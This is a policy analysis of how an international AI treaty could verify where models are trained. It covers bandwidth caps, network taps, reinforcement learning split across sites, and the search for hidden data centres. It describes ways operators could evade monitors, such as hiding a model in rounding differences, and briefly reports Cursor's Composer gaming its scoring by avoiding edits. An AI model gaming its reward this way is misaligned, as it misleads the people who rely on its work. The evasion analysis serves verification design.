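The most obvious way around a cap is to exchange gradients less often. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, does this in four steps:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps, using only its internal links.
3. The groups work out how far their parameters have moved and average these changes over the slow link.
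4. Every group applies the average and begins again.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor flagged.

A more careful evader would avoid a spike by spreading each exchange over the steps that follow it. A second alarm, for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, should catch that. A hard cap would be less effective against DiLoCo than against ordinary training. At one megabyte per second, DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send. The ordinary run moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half, so the cap would have made the DiLoCo run roughly twenty times as long and the ordinary run about 2,000 times as long.

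Scher and Thiergart expected evaders to do better still. In earlier research, a very small model had trained well with 500 steps between exchanges, while one with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than normal with 125. Other researchers had compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart rounded both savings to 100 and multiplied them, which they admit is imprecise, to get a 10,000-fold reduction. For DeepSeek-R1, that would leave:

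1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ÷ 10,000 ≈ 13 million bytes per second

The busy inference server in the earlier estimate needed 1.4 million, so the gap between training and inference would shrink from a factor of 100,000 to about ten.

### Where to set the cap

With that much compression, a cap of one megabyte per second would slow training about thirteenfold, so a run that normally took 29 days would take a little over a year. Scher and Thiergart wanted to slow training a hundredfold, so they chose a cap of 125 kilobytes per second. The same run would take more than eight years, but the inference server could deliver less than a tenth of its text.

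The operator could get most of that capacity back by compressing the text. Scher and Thiergart think a token could take less than one bit. Even at one bit each, 720,000 tokens per second would need only 90 kilobytes per second.

Formatting is a bigger problem. Companies that show customers an answer as the model writes it usually wrap each token in labels. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, updated in April 2026, put the total at 250 bytes per token. For a unit of 256 chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

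385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 million bytes per second

That is about seven times the traffic of the compressed training run, so a cap loose enough to allow ordinary formatting would not stop the training run. The operator would have to add the labels on the far side of the capped link, which is possible but requires rebuilding part of the service.

Chips also need to load models, and at 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. An evader could use these openings to exchange gradients, since a standard link of 400 gigabits per second could carry the whole DeepSeek-R1 gradient in 27 seconds. Allowing full speed only for data entering the group would prevent this, because a group that trains with others must also send its changes out. Sarbakysh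 and Moskvin also suggest loading models through a server that the inspectors trust, which would first check that each model was permitted.

A cap on the links between groups has no effect on training inside one, so the agreement must also limit how many chips a group may contain. Scher and Thiergart suggested 128. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation that MIRI assumed for its own limit, 128 H100s would need this long to reach 10²⁵ FLOP:

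10²⁵ ÷ (128 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or 2.5 years

Google, however, uses fast links to join more than 9,000 of its chips into a single group, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one such group. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the group would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 13 days. A site built from such groups would need major rewiring before a cap could make it safe.

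The operator could also install a hidden link. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training. They suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and using cameras and random inspections to check the cables. The equipment would be easy to remove, which helps if the parties later agree to allow more training. But a government leaving the agreement could also remove it and quickly restore the fast links, so a cap would provide little protection against an open breakout.

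### Taps and repeated computation

A network tap copies the data itself, not just the amount that a cap measures, so it can show what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps among six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Owners could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

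No company would let a rival government read its customers' conversations. In the design that Cankaya (2026) sets out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, inspectors therefore receive only hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a larger piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and the hash does not reveal the data. The procedure is as follows:

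1. Taps on the links into and out of a group of chips hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors. The operator receives an identical copy through a split optical fibre, and can check that nothing else is leaving.
2. The operator stores the original traffic and records which model produced each answer.
3. The inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre.
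4. These computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the same prompts and compare the answers.
5. The inspectors learn the result but do not see the data.

An operator who cannot supply matching data fails the check outright. A different answer is harder to interpret, because chips round their calculations and may add the same numbers in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding, or show that the operator used another model or other settings.

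The inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 checks, this gives:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the site. But inspectors can sample only traffic that crosses a tap. If the taps are at the edge of the building, a secret training run inside leaves no record until somebody tries to send out the model or its answers.

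Even then, the operator might hide the model in ordinary answers. As long as the inspectors have to tolerate rounding differences, the operator can choose between slightly different answers and so encode about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculated the worst case for a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

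At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in less than three days. Repeating each computation bit for bit would remove this hiding place. Cankaya argues this is feasible if the operator records a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. Nobody has yet tested the complete tap device.

Inspectors could also disrupt secret training directly by requiring the operator to fill the chips' memory with random data and then return randomly chosen parts of it. If the operator returns the correct data fast enough, the memory has no room left for a half-trained model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. Experiments are at an early stage, and the operator would have to interrupt service during each check.

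### Chips made for inference

Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. Most chips now sold for inference can also train models. Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as a chip for inference, but has since offered it for training as well. Training adds a backward pass, which consists largely of the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass used in inference, so a chip that can run inference can usually train with suitable software.

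Memory is more of an obstacle. In a common method of training, each parameter takes 16 bytes, because the chips also store its gradient and running averages of earlier gradients. Inference can take as little as one byte per parameter. For DeepSeek-R1, training would need about 10.7 terabytes and inference about 0.67. That makes training awkward on chips with little memory, but an owner with thousands of them could split the training across them if the links between them were fast, so a site full of inference chips would still need a cap.

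A chip with a model's parameters built permanently into its circuits is a much better barrier to training, because it cannot update them. The start-up Taalas designs such chips. However, changing the model requires buying new chips, and companies that replace their best models every few months are unlikely to accept that for their whole fleet. Such chips might suit older models that many people still use.

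### Costs and secrets

| Method | Cost to the operator | What inspectors learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on links between groups of chips | Little new equipment, but possible limits on images and formatting | Amount and timing of traffic | Training inside a group, or with very little communication |
| Taps at the edge of the site, with recomputation | Less than 0.01 per cent of the site's cost for the taps | Hashes, and results for a sample of the work | Training that stays inside the site |
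| Taps inside the site | About 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the site's cost | The same, for a sample of internal traffic | Copper links inside racks, which are hard to tap |
| Chips with built-in parameters | New chips for every new model | Which model the chips run | Ordinary chips hidden among them |

The low figure for taps at the edge comes from Cankaya's estimate that $885,000 of equipment could cover a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. The estimate allows for a hundred times the expected traffic but leaves out storage, the isolated computers and physical security. Cankaya's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the cost of materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the chips and servers they protect. For the whole system, he thinks operators would accept a cost of less than 10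 per cent, and preferably less than 1.

Secrecy may matter more to governments than these sums. Recomputation requires a rival's computers, inside a company's own building, to handle that company's models and customer data, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could be serious. A cap doesn't require this access. Its traffic figures might reveal how busy a site is and roughly how large its models are. That is closer to what the superpowers learned from each other's missile ranges. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore start with caps and use taps only at sites where a cap would interfere too much with lawful work.

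## Work that is both training and inference

A cap on network traffic can stop training without stopping inference only while training needs far more traffic than inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, narrows that gap because much of the work is inference. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the leading developers once improved their models mainly by training them on more text, but have shifted towards reinforcement learning.

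### Practising in one place and learning in another

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Copies of the model attempt a batch of tasks, such as fixing faults in a program.
2. A program scores the attempts, for example by testing the code.
3. A training cluster works out from the scores how the parameters should change, and updates them.
4. The cluster sends the new parameters to the copies, which start on the next batch.

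Only the third step changes the model, so the attempts could happen at inference sites. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Contributors' computers around the world made the attempts, and one trusted cluster updated the parameters. The attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this ratio to grow, because on harder tasks fewer attempts succeed and most attempts teach the model little.

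The split between attempts and updates varies between projects. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports dividing 512 chips evenly between the two for a model that operates computers. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that attempts can take 70 per cent of the computing resources when answers are long. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that attempts took 49 to 58 per cent of the time for each step.

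One company has already done this across an ocean. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, used clusters in the United States and Europe to make attempts for its Composer 2 model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that these clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and the other clusters downloaded them. The model has about a trillion parameters, but the changes came to only a handful of gigabytes. If that means five gigabytes, a link capped at one megabyte per second could deliver them in:

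5 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes

At the same speed, exchanging gradients once for DeepSeek-R1 would take 15.5 days. Allowing fast links only for incoming data would not help either, because a group that makes attempts needs only to receive parameters and send back text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the gap in traffic holds mainly for ordinary training that updates all the parameters.

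The changes are small because a step typically alters only 1 to 3 per cent of the values that the copies store, as Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL*. By sending only the altered values, they trained small models across up to four regions over ordinary connections, and came within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre.

### Whether practice counts

The way a rule counts the attempts can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' parameters, trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so this first stage took about:

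6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which made more than 100 million attempts. Each chip is worth roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. If they averaged 20 per cent of their rated speed, the second stage took:

10,500 × 2.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2 × 2.42 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two stages together used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵. But if only the updates count, and they took a fifth of the second stage's compute, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ and Reflection could have trained Beam anywhere.

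The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its regulators face the same question. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Attempts in reinforcement learning meet the second condition. The paper's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took 10¹¹, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

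The test is sensible, but inspectors would struggle to apply it at an inference site, because a model does the same computation whether it fixes a fault for practice or for a customer. Inspectors could more easily check how often the site updates the model's parameters, since a model in training needs new ones every few steps and a commercial service can use the same ones for weeks.

Suppose that an inference site may load only one new version of a model a day. Qwen-CUA's developers made 1,000 updates in about five days and did not let the copies fall more than four updates behind. With one new version a day, they could make only about four updates a day:

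1,000 updates ÷ 4 a day = 250 days

Such a limit would slow remote practice about fiftyfold without anyone reading the traffic. It might become less effective as developers learn to use older copies. *ECHO-2* (2026), another system with remote copies, already lets its user choose how out of date the copies may be.

### Text that one model writes for another

A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI did something like this in the last stages of training its Tülu 405B model. Several models answered prompts, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for training the original model. This step raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

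Erben and colleagues would not count the computation that produced the answers, because other developers could reuse the answers like any other text. They would count a teacher model's computation when the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token during the new model's training. They note, however, that the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

The uncounted part can be large. If the model that generates the text is the same size as the model trained on it, and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every token kept, compared with 6 for training.

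Counting this work would be fair in principle, but nobody can reliably tell from a text which model wrote it. A ban on sending such text to training sites would be no easier to enforce, because the text looks like the answers customers receive. An agreement would probably have to allow such transfers. Developers could then get more capability from a run below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training on synthetic data, which took about 2 per cent of the original computation. The parties would therefore have to lower the threshold from time to time.

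### Products that learn from their users

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its programming model on customers' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns the reactions into scores, updates the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, customers kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. For an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

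Each update is small. With five billion tokens and 32 billion active parameters, the figure for Composer 2, a cycle would take:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁹ ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

At one cycle every five hours, the updates alone would take almost six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But under a rule that counts all of a model's training, a model that had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release would cross that threshold after about seven months of live learning.

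Cursor could still comply, because it collects the reactions first and updates the parameters afterwards. It could send the data to a declared training site, then send the new version back to its inference sites. This would add only a small delay, but a limit of one new version a day would cut Cursor's releases from four or five a day to one. An exemption for live products would restore those releases, but it would also give evaders an obvious way to disguise remote practice.

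Frequent updates also make the model harder to check. Inspectors who rerun a sample of a site's work would need every version the site had used, and a small update can change how a model behaves. Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because its scoring did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the change through its own monitoring and corrected the scoring.

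### Customers who adapt a model in the cloud

Most fine-tuning uses far too little compute to matter for an arms control agreement. A company that adapts a 70-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens of its own documents needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some fine-tuning is far more extensive. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, another company's open model, and raised the model's score on Cursor's own programming test from 36.0 to 61.3. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the compute used in the first stage of training.

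Counting all of a model's training toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would have an absurd effect. If the original developer had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even a customer's smallest adjustment would count as part of a run above the threshold and would have to take place at a declared training site. Ordinary cloud providers could not offer fine-tuning of the best models.

A separate allowance for later training, perhaps 10²³ FLOP for each adapted model, would avoid this. MIRI's draft treaty bans post-training above that figure. Cloud companies would have to record how much computation each customer used on each model. A developer might still train ten versions under different customer names, each just below the limit, and average their parameters into one model. Erben and colleagues would add together the computation used to train each of the merged models. That is the right rule, but a cloud company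 could apply it only if it knew that the ten customers were working together.

### Fleets that serve by day and train by night

A service has fewer users at night, so its owner has a good reason to train models on the idle chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a method that would make this easier. It divides a training run among groups of chips that can join or leave while the others continue. A new group copies the model from a working group and then catches up. The researchers suggest using the method to "scavenge" spare computing capacity in different regions.

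Suppose that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents trains for eight hours a night at 40 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 28,800 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It would reach 10²⁵ in nine nights, so an allowance like START I's 45 days for mobile launchers visiting a test range would be far too long.

The parties could treat every site of this kind as a training site, which would be simple, but a cap on training hardware would then include chips that spend most of the day serving customers. They could instead forbid night-time training, which would leave expensive chips idle. Or they could divide each site into one part with fast links and another with capped links. Erben and colleagues give a technical reason to prefer separate hardware, since utilisation records cannot show how much of a chip's work belongs to each program when several run at once. The owner of a divided site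 would lose some flexibility, but inspectors would know where to look for training.

### One run on several campuses

Google's researchers also tested their method over long distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the researchers caution that this comparison is somewhat contrived because a company planning such a run would have bought faster links.

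In one simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 104 gigabits per second between data centres to keep the chips computing 90 per cent of the time. The new method needed 1.7, or 0.43 when the researchers compressed each number in the exchange to four bits. (Compressing to two bits made the model's prediction error 32 per cent worse.) Both speeds are well under MIRI's limit of 25 gigabits per second, so the sites would not count as one cluster under its draft. A frontier model would need to exchange more data, but each training step would also take longer, leaving more time for the transfer.

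An agreement could require each run to stay at one site, which would give inspectors a clear boundary to check. But the largest projects may not fit at one site. Cursor's training job for Composer 2 used chips in three regions because, according to Ruan and colleagues, no single region had room for the whole system. The restriction would also favour whichever country could build the largest single campus.

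It would be more practical to require every campus in a run to be on the list, and to add up their computation. The ABM Treaty similarly applied its limit of fifteen test launchers to all of a party's ranges together. The difficulty is that small sites could join a run secretly. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so a government that wanted to hide one would have a strong reason to divide it. The parties could not safely exempt medium-sized data centres just because none could do the work alone.

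### Better results without a large run

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. Writing a million tokens of reasoning takes a 100-billion-parameter model 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than four minutes on one H100 at full speed. Nobody would notice that much computation in a data centre, and no limit on training applies to it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives some reason to think that training limits would still matter. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. A rule on training sites would therefore still restrict some new abilities, although each side would get as much as it could from its existing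 models. To limit inference as well, the parties would have to cap the total number of chips, at a much greater cost to their economies.

AI agents that do research are a more serious problem for the rule, because they could make the threshold obsolete. Final training runs account for a minority of the computation that companies use for research and development (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Agents at an inference site could design many of those experiments and run the smaller ones there. A thousand experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each would use 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but no model would come near the threshold. Erben and colleagues would not count abandoned experiments toward the final model's total.

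If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If research agents raised the yearly improvement to ninefold, the figure would be:

10²⁶ ÷ 9² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers could then train the same model at an inference site without exceeding a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties could cap total training at each inference site, including experiments, at perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP a year. Universities and small companies would find the cap irritating, and the agents could still do research that needs no experiments. A ban on the research itself, which MIRI's draft includes, would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what people were asking their models to do.

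### Whether the distinction survives

Erben and colleagues write that the boundary between training and deployment is "rapidly dissolving". They are right as far as predicting a model's capabilities from the size of its training run is concerned, because inference now produces much of the material models learn from and adds to what they can do after training.

A rule about where training happens only needs to identify when a model's parameters are being updated. At any moment the parameters either change or stay the same, and a hash of the stored model would reveal a change. Composer 2, INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 all updated the model on a central system, even when the model's attempts at tasks ran far away. Updating a large model still takes many chips with fast links between them, or several groups of chips that regularly exchange their changes. Governments can define these updates and say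 where they may happen. The definition is weakest when the updates are a small part of the work, because a developer could hide a few thousand updating chips more easily than the whole fleet that makes the attempts. The threshold therefore has to include the attempts, even if the rule confines only the updates to declared sites.

The ABM Treaty's negotiators had a similar problem with large radars that had more than one possible use. A photograph could show whether an early-warning radar stood at the edge of the country, but the exemption for space-tracking radars depended on their purpose, and the Soviet Union used it to justify its radar near Krasnoyarsk. An exemption for products that learn from their users should therefore depend on the size and frequency of the updates, which inspectors can check, and not on the company's stated reasons for them.

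## Finding undeclared sites and inspecting declared ones

Power meters, bandwidth caps and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. A missile range's first launch reveals its location, but the start of a training run produces no comparable signal, so outsiders have to recognise a data centre by its size, equipment and power supply.

### What photographs show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' statements with satellite images. The builder Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the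 project also fell behind schedule.

At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15. It began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Analysts counted the cooling equipment and estimated that the site could draw between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to power about 140,000 to 360,000 H100s.

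The analysts already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown, because the buildings can look like any other large shed. Some Amazon designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and builders in hot countries may put substations indoors. An AI agreement could copy START I's ban on concealment at test ranges, but inspectors would struggle to tell concealment from ordinary building practice.

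Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

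The table combines their account of the equipment with Scher and colleagues' assessment of the prospects for finding clusters of each size. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | Prospect of finding it | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Transmission lines, substations | Easy | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Probably fairly easy | 29 days |
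| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Unclear | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | May be quite difficult | 8 years |

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the concern is clusters of about 1,000 chips, which could cross the threshold within a year and which outsiders might not be able to find. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as many chips to cross in the same time, and a single site of that size would probably be visible.

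Finding a site is harder if a government deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Such a site might not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. A government could also use the power supply of an existing factory. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

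### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers clusters of sixteen H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, as much as twenty American homes. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month.

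Utilities have already carried out searches like this. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at some 4,000 sites that each used roughly as much power as sixteen H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the power on its local lines and the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

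That comparison would not catch an evader who paid the bill and put the chips behind a factory's meter. Parshall assumes that a host would have to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a cluster of sixteen. Somebody would have to visit them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over two years and using fast 8-bit arithmetic, would need about 131 hidden clusters. The chance that *n* random visits miss all of them is approximately:

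(1 − 131 ÷ 235,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 per cent after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage 2,700.

A smaller run is harder to find because it uses fewer sites. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the evader needs only thirteen clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. In Parshall's worst case, where the evader can hide small clusters in much larger hosts, inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year.

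All of this assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters and that the chips run on grid power. Those assumptions are fair when a government is policing its own companies, but much weaker when the government itself is hiding the chips, because it can tell the utility what to report.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can also look for a hidden site by checking whether any chips are missing. They add up the chips a country has made or imported, then subtract those it has exported or destroyed and those at declared sites. Any chips left over are outside the declared sites.

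Suppose that a country has the following figures, in H100-equivalents:

| | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 1,200,000 | ±150,000 |
| Imported legally | 900,000 | ±30,000 |
| Smuggled in | 400,000 | ±250,000 |
| Exported or destroyed | −200,000 | ±50,000 |
| At declared sites | −2,150,000 | ±10,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 150,000 | ±300,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares. In thousands:

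√(150² + 30² + 250² + 50² + 10²) ≈ 300

The best estimate is that 150,000 chips are missing, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 450,000. Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty. Halving every other error would reduce the margin of error only to about 260,000. The margin for China may be wider, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s were smuggled into the country.

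To reveal a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, this country's accounts would have to be accurate to one chip in 2,300. Nobody is likely to achieve that with chips that have passed through dealers and smugglers. The method is better at putting an upper limit on the size of any secret project.

Real records of AI chips have similar gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But a chip's owner is not always a guide to its location, and the data centres that Epoch AI has identified from permits, company documents and satellite images hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips. A million chips would be enough for ten clusters, each able to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

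The accounts would improve with time if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, because the unknown stock could no longer grow and its chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Most of the searching would happen at the start of the agreement. Under MIRI's draft schedule, governments would find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages may give a state more opportunity to hide chips.

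### What visitors could check

Inside a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and follow the cables to see which machines belong together. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. A visit can therefore establish that the hardware matches the declaration and that nobody has broken the seals on the sensors, but the sensors have to monitor what the chips are doing.

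Inspectors can sometimes check a site without going inside. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that, under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the factory. Checks at the gate would also work for chips, which arrive by lorry, but not for a trained model, which can be sent out over a network cable.

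Companies would want to hide their models, data and code, but Daley warns that even harmless-looking totals can reveal secrets. A series of usage reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, though he admits nobody knows whether such a system would work against a state. Cryptography may help with part of the problem. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed calculation on private data and prove the result without revealing the data.

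Those methods need a precise claim to prove. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper published for the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check. For example, "no secret training" is too vague, but an inspector can confirm or refute the claim that "this building contains 40,000 chips with these serial numbers". The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and think that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

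### Military and intelligence sites

Neither government will readily let the other's inspectors into a data centre that its armed forces or spies use. MIRI's draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That reduces the risk of espionage but makes verification depend more on sensors that the host has good reason to distrust.

The parties could instead exempt a few secret sites and limit the number of chips there, perhaps with foreign inspectors checking deliveries at the gate. But 10,000 exempt H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Making that run take a year would require a limit of about 800 across all the exempt sites, far too few for a military that relied on AI. The two governments would probably have to choose between allowing inspectors close to their most secret computers and accepting a serious gap in the agreement.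 A higher threshold would make the choice easier, since 8,000 chips would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Who inspects

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In agreements with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. Such organisations used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

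A US-Chinese agreement would probably begin with mutual inspection and need an international body if other countries joined. In the data, all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment came from two-party treaties. Negotiators of a wider AI treaty would still have a multilateral model for the promise of non-interference, because Scher and colleagues find similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The figures show what governments have been willing to sign, not whether the inspections worked.

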